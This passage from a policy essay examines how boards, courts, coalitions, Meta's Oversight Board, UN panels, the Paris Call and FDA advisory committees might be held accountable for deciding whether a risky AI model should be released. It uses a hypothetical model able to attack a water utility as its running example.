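If the townspeople are entitled to a say in how much risk is acceptable, the company could put some of them on the body that decides. Suppose it replaces the five executives with a release board of 21 people, including engineers, security experts, water managers and residents chosen by lot. The board approves the water-utility model by 12 votes to 9, and an attack follows. If the company announced only that "the board approved the release", Hamilton was right that the public can't tell whom to blame. But if it published the votes by name, anyone can see which twelve people voted yes.

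Hamilton's warning about plural executives reappeared in the U.S. Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*, which lets the president dismiss members of a regulatory commission at will. The Court itself has nine members, yet anyone can find out who was responsible for the ruling. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote the majority opinion, which four other justices joined in full and Clarence Thomas joined except for one part. Sonia Sotomayor wrote a dissent that two colleagues joined. By contrast, Howard Lutnick alone signed the letter that took Anthropic's models offline, and the public still doesn't know exactly why.

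A group can leave a clearer record than a single official, but a record is not enough for accountability. US Supreme Court justices serve for life, and Congress can remove them only by impeachment, which it has never done.

### Names, reasons and consequences

Several devices can make the members of a group answerable, and they supply different parts of what Bovens means by accountability.

A recorded vote shows which members have to answer for a decision. Someone who knows only that the board split 12–9 can say only that each member is 57 per cent likely (12/21) to have voted yes, which is no basis for punishing anyone. Signed reasons explain why each member voted that way, which a list of votes can't do. Two members might both vote for release, one because she thinks the simulation was too easy and the other because he thinks the model's benefits justify a 5 per cent chance of an attack.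 If new tests show that the simulation was realistic, the first member misread the evidence, while the second may have read it correctly and accepted the risk.

A named chair gives outsiders someone to question about the process, such as whether the testers got to explain their disagreement and whether members had time to read the report. Making the chair answer for the outcome as well is riskier, because the other twenty members could then let the chair take the blame, even for a decision the chair voted against.

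Fixed terms protect members from dismissal while they serve. If members can serve again, whoever decides on reappointment becomes the forum that judges them at the end of each term. A single non-renewable term removes both the pressure to win reappointment and the penalty of being refused it. If members can be removed only for cause, anyone who wants to dismiss one has to name a failing, which the member can dispute. A court can also demand the board's records and overturn its decision, though courts tend to ask whether a body had the authority to decide and followed its own procedure, not whether it decided wisely.

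These devices have no fixed size limit, but they take more work in larger groups. A regulator could question 21 people about their reasons but could hardly question an assembly of 150. Large bodies can reduce the work by letting members sign a shared opinion, as the justices do.

### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

Publicity may also change how members behave during a meeting, sometimes for the worse. The US Federal Reserve provided an accidental test of this. Its Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, has 19 members, 12 of whom vote at a time. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed the tapes did not survive. In October 1993, under pressure from politicians, chairman Alan Greenspan revealed that the archives held nearly verbatim transcripts. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts, and later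 agreed to publish new ones five years after each meeting. Greenspan had warned Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

In *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017) used software to compare the transcripts from about four years on either side of the discovery. They counted words, questions and figures. They also grouped words that tended to occur together into topics, to measure how closely one member's remarks resembled another's. Their main sample was the members serving at the time of the discovery.

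Greenspan was partly right. When members discussed where to set interest rates, they made on average 15.7 per cent fewer separate statements and asked 29.4 per cent fewer questions, but spoke about 30 per cent more words and cited 44.6 per cent more numbers. They seem to have delivered prepared speeches more often and argued less.

Some of this may have had other causes, since the economy changed over those years and Fed staff began lightly editing the transcripts after 1993, which could have removed short interjections. Hansen and colleagues therefore compared newcomers with veterans who attended the same meetings. In theory, newcomers should react more to publicity, because outsiders know less about their ability and outsiders' opinions can do more to help or harm their careers. Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St. Louis Fed, said that a young, career-minded president with a family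 to feed "tends to be more moderate in his opposition to Governors".

Newcomers did react more. In the interest-rate discussion, they cut back on questions more than colleagues with 20 more years at the Fed, and the difference was about half the average number of questions before the discovery. Relative to the veterans, they also covered fewer topics and spoke less like members about to dissent from Greenspan's proposal. This last effect was small, about 3.5 per cent, and the committee as a whole showed no significant change on that measure. Publicity seems to have made inexperienced members more conformist without silencing the committee.

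It also seems to have made them work harder. Before they discuss interest rates, members report on the economy in statements prepared in advance. In these statements, newcomers used more figures and covered more topics than they had before, relative to the veterans. To weigh this benefit against the conformity, Hansen and colleagues measured how far each member's topics reappeared in other members' later remarks, giving more weight to influence over members who were themselves influential. Newcomers gained influence, especially over Greenspan. The researchers conclude that the extra preparation mattered at least as much as the conformity. That is a reasonable inference about how informative the newcomers were, but the study did not test whether the committee set better interest rates as a result.

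The residents would be the newcomers on the release board. A nurse who didn't follow the testers' disagreement might hesitate to ask about it if every word were going to be published, even though her question might expose a weakness in the simulation. Delaying publication might not help, since the Fed's newcomers grew more cautious even with a five-year delay. The company could instead publish each member's vote and signed reasons and keep the discussion private. Having to defend their reasons would still make members prepare, but they could ask naive questions safely. The Fed's experience suggests this is sensible, but doesn't directly test it.

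### Who gets the blame in a coalition

Conformity weakens accountability as well as judgement, because outsiders learn a lot from open disagreement. The best evidence on how shared power affects accountability comes from coalition governments. When a single party governs through a recession, voters know whom to punish, but when several parties govern together, each can blame the others. Plescia and Kritzinger (2021) report in *When Marriage Gets Hard* that earlier research found voters hold coalition parties to account less than they do single-party governments, and to that extent Hamilton was right about shared power.

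Plescia and Kritzinger examined whether this changes when coalition partners quarrel in public. They combined voter surveys from 2004, 2009 and 2014, covering 25 European countries, with a database of news reports that recorded how often governing politicians clashed or cooperated. In coalitions that got along, voters' opinions of the economy had little effect on whether they supported the government. In quarrelsome ones, voters who thought the economy had got worse were considerably more likely to turn against the parties in power. Where the partners shared responsibility for the economy, voters punished them equally.

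Plescia and Kritzinger argue that public conflict helps voters see who did what. Quarrelsome governments may differ from harmonious ones in other ways, so the quarrels may not fully explain why voters punish them more. Still, the finding makes it hard to attribute voters' leniency toward coalitions to the number of parties alone.

In *Collective Decision Making and the Economic Vote*, Duch and Falcó-Gimeno (2021) used 297 surveys from 28 democracies between 1988 and 2010 to study which coalition partner gets the blame. The prime minister's party usually gets most of it. But where each party runs its own areas of policy without much interference, some of the blame shifts from the prime minister's party to the finance minister's. In online experiments in Ireland and the Netherlands, people who read about a coalition that divided its work this way also punished the finance minister's party more.

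Duch and Falcó-Gimeno think voters look for whoever had the power to propose the policy, as participants did in earlier laboratory experiments with majority votes. Voters can do this only if they know who holds which job. In 14 of 19 countries, at least half of the people surveyed could identify their finance minister, but in Canada and the United States fewer than a third could.

Both studies look at coalitions of a few parties, so they can't show what happens when 21 people share a decision. But they suggest that members of a group find it harder to escape blame when outsiders can see who proposed the decision and who opposed it. The release board could therefore publish the name of the member who proposed approving the model. That member would probably get more than a fair share of the blame, since eleven others also voted yes, but expecting this would give them a good reason to check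 the tests before proposing approval.

Adding bodies can also blur responsibility, even if each is small. *A research note on accountability and institutional clarity* finds that the link between voters' satisfaction with the economy and their support for the governing parties also depends on how a country divides power between levels of government. If a model needed approval from a company board, a federal agency and a state, each could blame the other two after an attack, much as OpenAI and the government could have blamed each other over GPT-5.6.

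### Dismissing a commissioner

Voters have to wait for an election to remove an official, but a superior with the power to dismiss can act at once. The Supreme Court's ruling concerned that power. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition and consumer-protection law, has five commissioners who serve staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The 1914 law that created it allowed the president to remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump dismissed the two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of these. He told them their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

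Slaughter sued and lost. On 29 June 2026 the Court held by six votes to three that the restriction was unconstitutional, and overruled a 1935 precedent that had upheld it. Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, that other officials exercise it on his behalf, and that he can answer to the public for them only if he can remove them. This reasoning closely matches Grant and Keohane's delegation model. Roberts contrasted the single president with the early American states, where most governors needed a council's consent to act. Charles Pinckney, a delegate to the Constitutional Convention, had said that an able council would thwart a president, while with a weak one "he will shelter himself under their sanction".

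Sotomayor replied that some decisions, such as those about nuclear energy and the safety of consumer products, should depend on expertise and judgement as well as on who holds office. The Court had made a similar point in 1935, that officials can't be relied on to act independently of someone who can fire them at will. Even Neil Gorsuch, who voted with the majority, wrote that electoral accountability "cannot be the only thing". He worried that the president now controlled the agencies' power to make rules and judge cases as well as to enforce the law.

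American law had previously been more willing to protect a group than a single official. In 2020 the Court struck down the same kind of protection for the sole director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Roberts and two other justices suggested that Congress could solve this by putting several people in charge of the bureau, but that would no longer work after the 2026 ruling.

Hamilton was warning about how many people hold power, however, and the ruling did not change that number. The Federal Trade Commission still has five seats, but the president can now fire any commissioner at will. On the majority's own reasoning, then, a five-member body can be accountable as long as somebody can dismiss its members.

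Dismissal at will is a strong consequence, but it can happen without the other parts of accountability, because the president does not have to ask commissioners for an explanation, judge their conduct or find fault with it. Requiring cause makes dismissal harder but ties it to something the official did, which a court can then examine. On the day it ruled on Slaughter, the Court left in place an order that keeps Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, in office while the courts consider whether Trump had cause to dismiss her. Ballotpedia reports that Roberts wrote that lifting the order would turn for-cause protection into "little more than at-will employment". The majority made an exception for the Federal Reserve because of its history, but the dissenters thought the majority had not justified it.

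Congress now has less freedom in designing a commission to oversee AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that Congress probably can't protect commissioners from dismissal if they wield executive power, which includes issuing binding rules for private companies. A federal commission that could stop a company from releasing a model would almost certainly wield executive power, though a purely advisory one might not. The *Slaughter* ruling does not apply to company boards, and other countries can still protect their commissioners.

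Congress could recover some of the lost independence through the voting rules. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or a supermajority large enough to need at least one vote from the minority party. Either rule would slow the commission down, and a president could stop it from making decisions by dismissing the minority members and not replacing them. Companies could then release no new models if they needed the commission's approval, but could release any model if the rules allowed release unless the commission objected.

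### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has set up an Oversight Board about the same size as the imaginary release board and given up the power to dismiss its members over their decisions. Meta announced the Board in 2018, after scandals over privacy and hate speech, and the Board chose its first cases in October 2020. It had 21 members from around the world according to *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, its report on its first five years, and 20 according to its later count. The members are experts with varied political, cultural and professional backgrounds, and Meta's users did not elect them.

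When the Board rules on whether a particular post should stay up, Meta has to comply. When it recommends a change of policy, Meta may refuse but has to reply publicly within 60 days. In the terms used for AI releases, the Board is the deciding body for single posts and an advisory body on policy, where Meta has a duty to respond.

The Oversight Board reports that Meta has obeyed its rulings and has implemented 75 per cent of more than 300 recommendations. Its report does not give the total number of rulings. Meta's summary, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026), counts 326 recommendations that the company had responded to by the end of 2025. The two figures do not conflict, because Meta's count can include recommendations it refused.

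Both organisations benefit from a high percentage, since the Board wants to show that it matters and Meta wants to show that it listens. The Board's staff do at least track implementation separately and ask Meta for proof. A bigger weakness is that the percentage counts every recommendation equally. Meta now tells users which rule they broke but does not regularly publish the data it uses to check the accuracy of its enforcement, and these two recommendations count the same. A company could therefore get a high score by accepting all the easy recommendations and refusing the difficult ones.

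Some of the changes were substantial. An Iranian protest slogan can mean either "death to" or "down with" the country's supreme leader, and the Board ruled that Meta should not have treated it as a threat. Meta then allowed the slogan during the protests, and Instagram posts containing it rose by 29 per cent across the same accounts, groups and pages. The Board also made 32 recommendations on "cross-check", a programme that gave prominent users' posts extra reviews before Meta removed them. Meta admitted to "a lack of governance" and later reported that it was clearing most of the review queue far faster. But the public first learned about the programme from a whistleblower, and a body that depends on the company for information can miss the company's most serious failings.

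The Board can decide an urgent case within 30 days of accepting it. That might just be fast enough for the water-utility model, if the competitor were slow. Policy changes take much longer. In its first year the Board asked for a plan for handling crises, which Meta produced in August 2022. In 2023 it asked for a way to measure the company's work on elections, and Meta confirmed in June 2025 that it had one. A developer might release several generations of models in two years.

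Speed matters less for the Board than it would for a release board, because the Board mostly reviews things that have already happened. Meta can restore a post it wrongly removed, although the post may no longer matter by then. The Board's binding power also covers very little of what Meta does. In 2026 the Board began a trial of reviewing decisions about whole accounts, but it still has no binding say over new products or the rules themselves.

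The limits of that remit became obvious in January 2025, when Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, rely instead on notes written by users, and loosen its rules on hateful conduct. These changes affected far more speech than any ruling on a single post could, and Meta did not need the Board's consent to make them. In April the Board criticised the company for announcing them hastily and outside its regular procedure. Later that year, Turner reports, the Board agreed to advise Meta on extending the user-written notes to other countries, but the American decision was already in force by then.

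Hardly anyone can hold the Board to account for its rulings, although it holds Meta to account for individual decisions. The Board publishes its reasons, including minority views, and anyone can criticise them. But panels of five members prepare the rulings before the full Board votes, and the public does not learn who sat on a panel or how anyone voted. If a ruling proves disastrous, outsiders can blame only the Board as a whole. There is a case for anonymity, because a decision about a politically dangerous post might put a member at risk. This case is weaker for a release board, whose members would be less likely to anger a violent government.

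The Board's design also makes consequences for its members rare. The co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, in *Why Don't All Tech Companies Have Independent Oversight?*, write that Facebook "could not fire us for decisions it did not like". Members serve fixed terms. Under the Board's charter, the trustees who hold its money can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct, but not for a decision about content. Users can send comments, and the Board has received more than 11,000 comments, but users can't vote members out. No court hears appeals against the Board's judgement of a post. Under Grant and Keohane's participation model, the Board should answer to Meta's users, about 95 per cent of whom live outside the United States.

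Meta has the strongest sanction over the Board. It funds the Board through a trust and can't take back money it has already committed if it dislikes a ruling. But the trust fully funds the Board only up to 2027. No other social media company has joined the arrangement, though Aswad and colleagues urge all platforms to accept some form of independent oversight. Meta can therefore hold the Board to account by declining to fund it further, without giving a reason. If a release board were funded the same way, members considering whether to block a lucrative model would know that the company would soon decide their budget.

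## What have multistakeholder AI bodies been able to decide?

Meta has to obey its Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts. According to *How to design an AI ethics board*, by Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, no other AI ethics board could make binding decisions in 2023. Broad bodies elsewhere in AI have had to rely on advice, publicity and persuasion. Some are panels of outside experts, and others are multistakeholder bodies, with members from several interested groups, such as companies, governments, civil society and researchers.

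Most of the boards that Schuett and colleagues list have 8 to 22 members. They note that a larger board can take more cases and include more kinds of people, while a smaller one agrees more easily but suffers more if one member has a conflict of interest. As a rule of thumb, they suggest basing the size on the workload.

How a board counts a majority can change its decision. Suppose 12 members of a 20-member board attend a vote on the water-utility model. A majority of those present is seven votes, but a majority of all members is eleven, so almost everyone in the room would have to agree. Schuett and colleagues warn that high thresholds can bias a board towards inaction. Inaction holds a model back only if the company needs the board's approval.

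A company can make a board's decisions binding by signing a contract with a separate legal entity, as Meta did. The board still can't physically stop a release, and if the company ignores it, the worst legal consequence is liability for breach of contract. An internal committee can get information more easily, but the company can disband it. Schuett and colleagues expect many companies to oppose a binding board because it would reduce their own power.

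### Two boards that lost their members

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in March 2019. The company picked all eight members, who included several academics, a former American diplomat, the head of a drone company and Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. The council was to meet four times a year and publish a summary of its discussions, but it would have had no power over any product.

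More than two thousand Google employees signed a petition to remove James over her statements about transgender people and immigrants. One member, the economist Alessandro Acquisti, resigned in protest. Google dissolved the council little more than a week after announcing it, before it had met.

The dispute was about who should be on the council. Its size does not explain the failure, since eight people are few enough to hold a discussion. James made the council politically broader, but the petitioners thought this breadth came at the expense of people whom AI systems might harm. Google had not said whom the members should represent, so neither side could appeal to an agreed standard. Schuett and colleagues suggest leaving the first appointments to a formation committee with enough time and expertise. That might have prevented a careless choice, but a committee picked by Google would still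 have had to decide which disagreements should be represented on the council.

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, kept its AI ethics board for three years. The board had eleven seats and two official meetings a year. Axon appointed the first members and paid each member $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for every meeting attended. In 2019 the board advised Axon not to put facial recognition on its body cameras, and the company agreed. In June 2022 Axon announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board first. Nine of the eleven members resigned, and Axon put the project on hold amid the outcry.

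The board was equally powerless on both occasions. It could influence Axon only if the company was willing to listen, and it could do little beforehand if it wasn't consulted. Its members' strongest remaining option was to resign publicly, which they could do only once. Axon later set up a new council to give feedback on a limited number of products.

### The Partnership on AI

The Partnership on AI is much broader than either board. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded it in 2016 as a non-profit that would bring companies together with universities and campaign groups. It grew to more than a hundred member organisations. Its founders divided its board seats equally between companies and non-profits, so the companies could not outvote everyone else. But the Partnership had no power to make a member change a product, and it depended on company money and cooperation.

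Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned from the Partnership in October 2020. It wrote in its resignation letter that it had not seen the Partnership change the companies' attitudes or get them to consult civil society systematically, and that the role of groups like itself was shrinking. It also wanted a ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, and did not expect to advance that position inside an organisation built on cooperation with the companies.

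These are the reasons of one dissatisfied member, and Access Now could not see every conversation inside the companies. But they show a problem that equal board seats do not solve. A company that disagrees with the Partnership can keep selling its product, while a campaign group that disagrees can only keep arguing or leave. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, warn more generally that companies may keep contentious matters off the agenda, and that seeking consensus can hide who lost. They want outsiders to be able to organise, get independent information and challenge decisions through institutions that the company does not control.

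The Partnership has since produced useful work. In late 2020 it launched the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near misses, which an independent non-profit later took over. In 2023 it published practices for labelling and handling AI-generated media, and supporters of the practices agreed to report on how they applied them. The same year it issued guidance on deploying foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build products. The guidance favoured starting with staged or restricted access for the most capable models.

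A developer could follow that advice with the water-utility model by opening it first to a few vetted security firms. It could also ignore the advice without penalty. If it did restrict access, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the guidance was the reason, because developers had used staged releases before the Partnership recommended them.

### Forty scientists and 163 delegations

The United Nations has separated expertise from political representation by creating two bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives governments and others a place to discuss it.

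The panel has 40 members. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that they came from more than 2,600 candidates reviewed by two UN agencies and the UN's digital office. Guterres recommended the 40, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 for three years. The United Nations recorded 117 votes in favour and two against, from the United States and Paraguay. Desmarais (2026) reported for Euronews that Russia, China and America's European allies voted in favour.

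In Pitkin's terms, the panel has a kind of authorisation that Google's council lacked, since most of the world's governments voted to appoint it. Its members also come from a range of regions and are balanced between men and women. But they serve in a personal capacity, so a member from Kenya does not speak for Kenya. Minkara, of the UN's Washington information centre, says they come from academia, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations. CADE (2026), a civil-society project on digital governance, describes them as independent of governments and companies. Both can be true, but then a member's independence depends partly on whether they can set aside an employer's interests.

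The panel launched its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, about ten months after the General Assembly created it. According to IISD, a sustainable-development research institute, the report warns that current safeguards can't keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The panel will publish an assessment every year, but it cannot order a developer to hold back a model or require a government to explain why it disagrees with the findings.

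The Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that more than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries and representatives of over 1,000 organisations. The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, later published a summary of the discussions and of "emerging areas of convergence". Its recurring themes included human rights, the protection of children and the gap in AI between rich and poor countries. Chairs can record where people seemed to agree without all 163 delegations accepting each sentence, but for the same reason their summary doesn't commit any delegation to anything.

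The panel launched its report on the day Anthropic's Fable 5 returned to the public, and the Dialogue met while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was still restricted, but neither UN body had any authority over either model. The Dialogue's next session is due in May 2027, and developers will probably have released several more models by then.

The Dialogue did give a hearing to countries that usually have no access to the companies or the White House. Before the vote on the panel, Uruguay's representative, speaking for a large bloc of developing countries, had asked for their fair inclusion in shaping AI governance. Being heard is some progress, but it falls well short of influence over a model that might break into a water utility in Montevideo.

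### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, a smaller group of governments and companies tried to agree on something more specific. French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a discussion with about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, some of whom signed a declaration called the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups as its first signatories. The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI.

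The Call stayed open to new endorsements, and the lists soon differed. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but left out Sakana AI, a Japanese company on the Canadian list. The wording also differed slightly, as the Dutch version calls for urgent results on "verification", a word missing from the same sentence in the Canadian version.

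The absentees matter more than these discrepancies. The United States and China did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussion. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Google and Meta did not sign either. The Call therefore covers two of the leading American developers but not their main competitors or their government. If a signatory held back the water-utility model, Google could still release a similar one.

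The signatories did make some concrete promises. Developers are to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to be able to shut down any model they control, even during training or internal use. Governments are to offer whistleblowers confidential channels. All signatories are to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and create a shared public repository, which could include testing methods.

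But the Call contains no deadlines and leaves developers a lot of discretion. They will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". The Call requires a shutdown mechanism but doesn't specify when anyone has to use it. On incidents, the signatories recognised the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Stanciuc points out that the signatories set no common limits on risk, and reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the Call is too weak.

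The strongest clause promises "strict compliance" with safety standards that competent national authorities have set or recognised. This could matter a lot in a country with clear standards. But for OpenAI and Anthropic, the most important national authority is American, and the US government has neither signed the Call nor published its own testing framework.

It is too early to judge the results. Anthropic announced a pause in general releases of new frontier models three weeks after signing, but the Call had not required one, and Dario Amodei had been arguing for a slower pace since September. A better test will be whether the shared repository exists in a year and whether it contains anything a developer would have preferred to keep private.

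### Diamonds and clothing factories

Other industries have used broad voluntary schemes for longer. In *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020), the research group MSI Integrity reviewed 40 international schemes in which companies, campaign groups and sometimes governments set standards for business conduct. It concluded that the schemes had not proved effective at holding companies to account, protecting people from abuse or giving victims a remedy. Many had weak standards or inadequate monitoring. Only about one in eight gave people affected by the industry a place on its governing body, so a scheme with many kinds of organisation could still leave out the workers or villagers it was meant to help.

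Defenders of such schemes reply that the schemes operate where governments often fail to enforce the law, and should be compared with having no scheme at all. They also object to judging very different schemes together, since some certify products while others mainly help companies learn from one another. Both replies have some merit. A review of a scheme's rules and governance can show that it is badly designed to protect workers, but measuring how many abuses it prevented would require comparable workplaces outside it. Defenders need the same comparison to show that a scheme worked.

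The Kimberley Process, which is meant to keep conflict diamonds out of international trade, shows how a voting rule can limit a body that has real power. Participating governments must control their trade in rough diamonds and may not trade them with countries outside the scheme. Industry and civil society attend as observers. But governments can change the rules only by consensus. The definition of a conflict diamond covers stones that finance rebel movements but not violence by a government's own forces, and a few governments have repeatedly blocked attempts to widen it. Global Witness, a campaign group that had helped expose the trade, left in 2011 over the scheme's failures. An AI body with the same rule could restrict the water-utility model only if the developer's own government agreed.

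The Bangladesh Accord was more successful. After the Rana Plaza factory building collapsed in 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people, clothing brands and trade unions signed a five-year agreement on factory safety. More than 200 companies eventually joined. Brands and unions had equal numbers of seats on the steering committee, with a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization. Independent engineers inspected more than 1,600 factories and published their findings. Brands had to stop buying from suppliers that refused to make repairs, and unions could take a brand to binding arbitration. Unions did this twice, and both brands settled. By the end of the five years, factories had repaired most of the hazards the engineers first found.

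The Accord had advantages that an AI scheme would lack. A disaster had just put the brands under enormous pressure, and engineers already knew what made a building safe. The brands were also agreeing to police their suppliers, which is easier than agreeing to hold back their own best product. But the scheme had consequences for the brands even though they paid for the inspections and helped govern it.

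### Size, power and dependence

People commonly attribute the weak results of broad bodies to too many members, a lack of binding power, or dependence on the companies they oversee. The table sets out these explanations for the main cases.

| Body | Size | Power to bind companies | Dependence on companies | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's council | 8 people | None | Google chose the members and could dissolve the council | Dissolved before its first meeting |
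| Axon's board | 11 people | None | Axon appointed the first members and paid them | Axon followed its advice in 2019 and bypassed it in 2022 |
| Partnership on AI | Over 100 organisations | None | Companies founded it and helped to fund it | Voluntary guidance and an incident database |
| UN panel | 40 people | None | No company appoints its members | A preliminary report |
| Paris Call | 20 first signatories | None of its own | Developers chose whether to sign | Promises without deadlines |
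| Bangladesh Accord | Over 200 companies, plus unions | Arbitration | Brands funded it and held half the committee seats | Repairs in most inspected factories |

The cases count most against the idea that size is the main problem. The two smallest bodies collapsed, and the Accord, which had the most company signatories, achieved the most. But a small steering committee ran the Accord day to day, so it shows that many parties can accept a binding arrangement, not that 200 of them can decide a case together. Size may matter more when members have to negotiate a text. The Paris Call is more specific than the summary of the much larger Global Dialogue, but its signatories were also a self-selected group willing to sign something, so the comparison doesn't show whether the text is more specific because there were fewer members or because they were more willing.

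None of the AI bodies in the table settled a deployment decision, because none had binding power. Companies do not choose the UN panel's members, but the panel still cannot stop a release, so independence alone is not enough. Advice can sometimes work without formal power, as Axon's board showed in 2019. Schuett and colleagues also credit an internal committee at DeepMind with a key role in the release of AlphaFold, the company's protein-structure system. But an advisory body depends on the decision-maker being willing to listen each time.

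The effect of depending on companies is harder to isolate. At Google, Axon and the Partnership, company influence and a lack of binding power came together, so we can't tell from their records which did more damage. The Accord and Meta's Oversight Board suggest that a company-funded body can still have power if the companies agree in advance to be bound by its decisions. This evidence is limited because companies choose what to give up, and Meta kept control of its products. A company might likewise obey a binding release board but send it only models that it did not mind delaying.

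No AI company has yet given a broad, independent body a binding vote on the release of a frontier model, so the cases can show only that weaker arrangements failed to control releases, not how well a binding vote would work.

### Shared facts and norms

Most of these bodies could fairly say that they were not asked to decide anything. The United Nations says governments created its panel to ensure that international discussions are "informed by the best available evidence". An account from Fudan University describes the panel as drawing scattered research into a factual baseline for all countries, while the Dialogue connects that research to policy. By that standard, the panel should not be faulted for taking no action on the water-utility model.

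Shared facts could help with such a decision, because part of the testers' disagreement is about whether the simulated utility was realistic. If developers and governments used a common set of tests, as the Paris signatories propose, the company could compare its result with those of earlier models and ask outsiders to repeat the test. A competitor would also find it harder to claim that its similar model was safer. The people who design the tests would not need to vote on the release, and they may find it easier to agree on a method if no particular product depends on the result.

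Norms can also gain force later. Journalists, employees and legislators can criticize a company for breaking a specific published promise, and a regulator can turn a voluntary practice into a rule. The EU did something like this when it linked its code of practice for general-purpose AI to a binding law. MSI Integrity accepted that multistakeholder schemes can be good places for learning, dialogue and building trust, but objected to relying on them to protect people.

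That objection also applies to AI. Companies can use an ethics body mainly for publicity, which Schuett and colleagues call "ethics washing", and governments can treat a meeting as a reason to delay a law. A body that gathers facts also needs access to them. The UN panel can bring published research together, but it has no power to demand a developer's unpublished test results, which may be more informative about the developer's next model. The Paris repository might help, but its signatories promised to publish only non-sensitive findings, which would probably exclude the details of how a model broke into a simulated water utility.

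## Can a body consult widely and still leave one decider responsible?

Before releasing the water-utility model, a company could ask outside testers, water managers and the town's residents for advice and still leave the decision to its chief executive. It would gain some of the knowledge of a broad body, and everyone would know whom to question afterwards. But the company could mishandle any step between asking for advice and deciding, sometimes on purpose.

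### From the question to the review

The company first has to decide what to ask. If it asks everyone whether the model is safe, the testers will probably talk about the simulation and the residents about whether anyone should build such a thing. It would learn more by asking the testers whether the model could get further at a real utility, and the residents how much risk to their water supply they would accept and for what benefit. The company can also rig the answer through its choice of question, for example by asking only which safeguards should accompany a release it has already decided on.

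Next, the company gathers advice from groups it named in advance. If it picks advisers after seeing the test results, it can pick people who will agree with it. It can also ask the right people but give them all the same flattering summary, and then twenty opinions may be worth little more than one.

It then publishes the advice before the decision, leaving out details that would help an attacker. If it waits until afterwards, the chief executive can quote the parts that support the decision, and nobody can use the rest to challenge the decision in time. The exception for dangerous details is necessary, but a company could misuse it to withhold anything embarrassing.

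The chief executive decides by a fixed date and gives reasons. A duty to respond requires a decider to answer the advice publicly and explain any departure from it. Without a deadline, the company could keep consulting until the competitor's release made the question pointless. The company should also settle beforehand what happens if the date passes without a decision. For this model, the default should probably be that it stays unreleased. The reasons can still be empty, since a statement that the company "carefully considered all views" would fit any decision.

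Finally, someone reviews the choice. The reviewer, who is the forum in Bovens's sense, needs to see both the advice and the reasons. This step fails if the reviewer depends on the chief executive for information or a job, or if a bad review has no consequences.

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and Sam Altman decides, so one person is responsible, but consulting an internal group is not wide consultation. Medicines regulators have used outside advisers for much longer, and researchers have counted how often regulators follow their advice.

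### Votes on new medicines

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which prescription drugs companies may sell in the United States. Before a difficult decision, it can convene an advisory committee made up mostly of outside scientists and doctors, with some members who represent patients, consumers or industry. The committee discusses the evidence at a meeting that the law normally requires to be public. It usually votes, but the FDA doesn't have to follow the vote.

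The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually acts in line with its advisory committees' votes. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) identified 409 meetings between 2010 and 2021 and compared 298 votes on new drugs, new uses for existing drugs, safety measures and withdrawals with the agency's later actions. By November 2022, those actions had matched 262 of the votes, or 88 per cent.

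Some of this agreement would occur even if the FDA ignored the votes, because committees usually vote yes and the agency usually approves. On new drugs, committees voted yes 149 times and no 66 times, and within a year the FDA had approved 135 of those 215 drugs. The FDA's decisions matched the votes 86 per cent of the time, compared with the roughly 55 per cent expected if the two had been unrelated.

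Researchers have reached apparently opposite conclusions about whether the FDA or its advisers are more cautious. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) examined 376 meetings with votes between 2008 and 2015. The FDA went against its advisers 22 per cent of the time and was stricter in 62 of the 83 disagreements, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA goes against AdComm votes 22% of the time, study finds*. Daval and colleagues found that the FDA was more lenient in 20 of 25 disagreements over new drugs.

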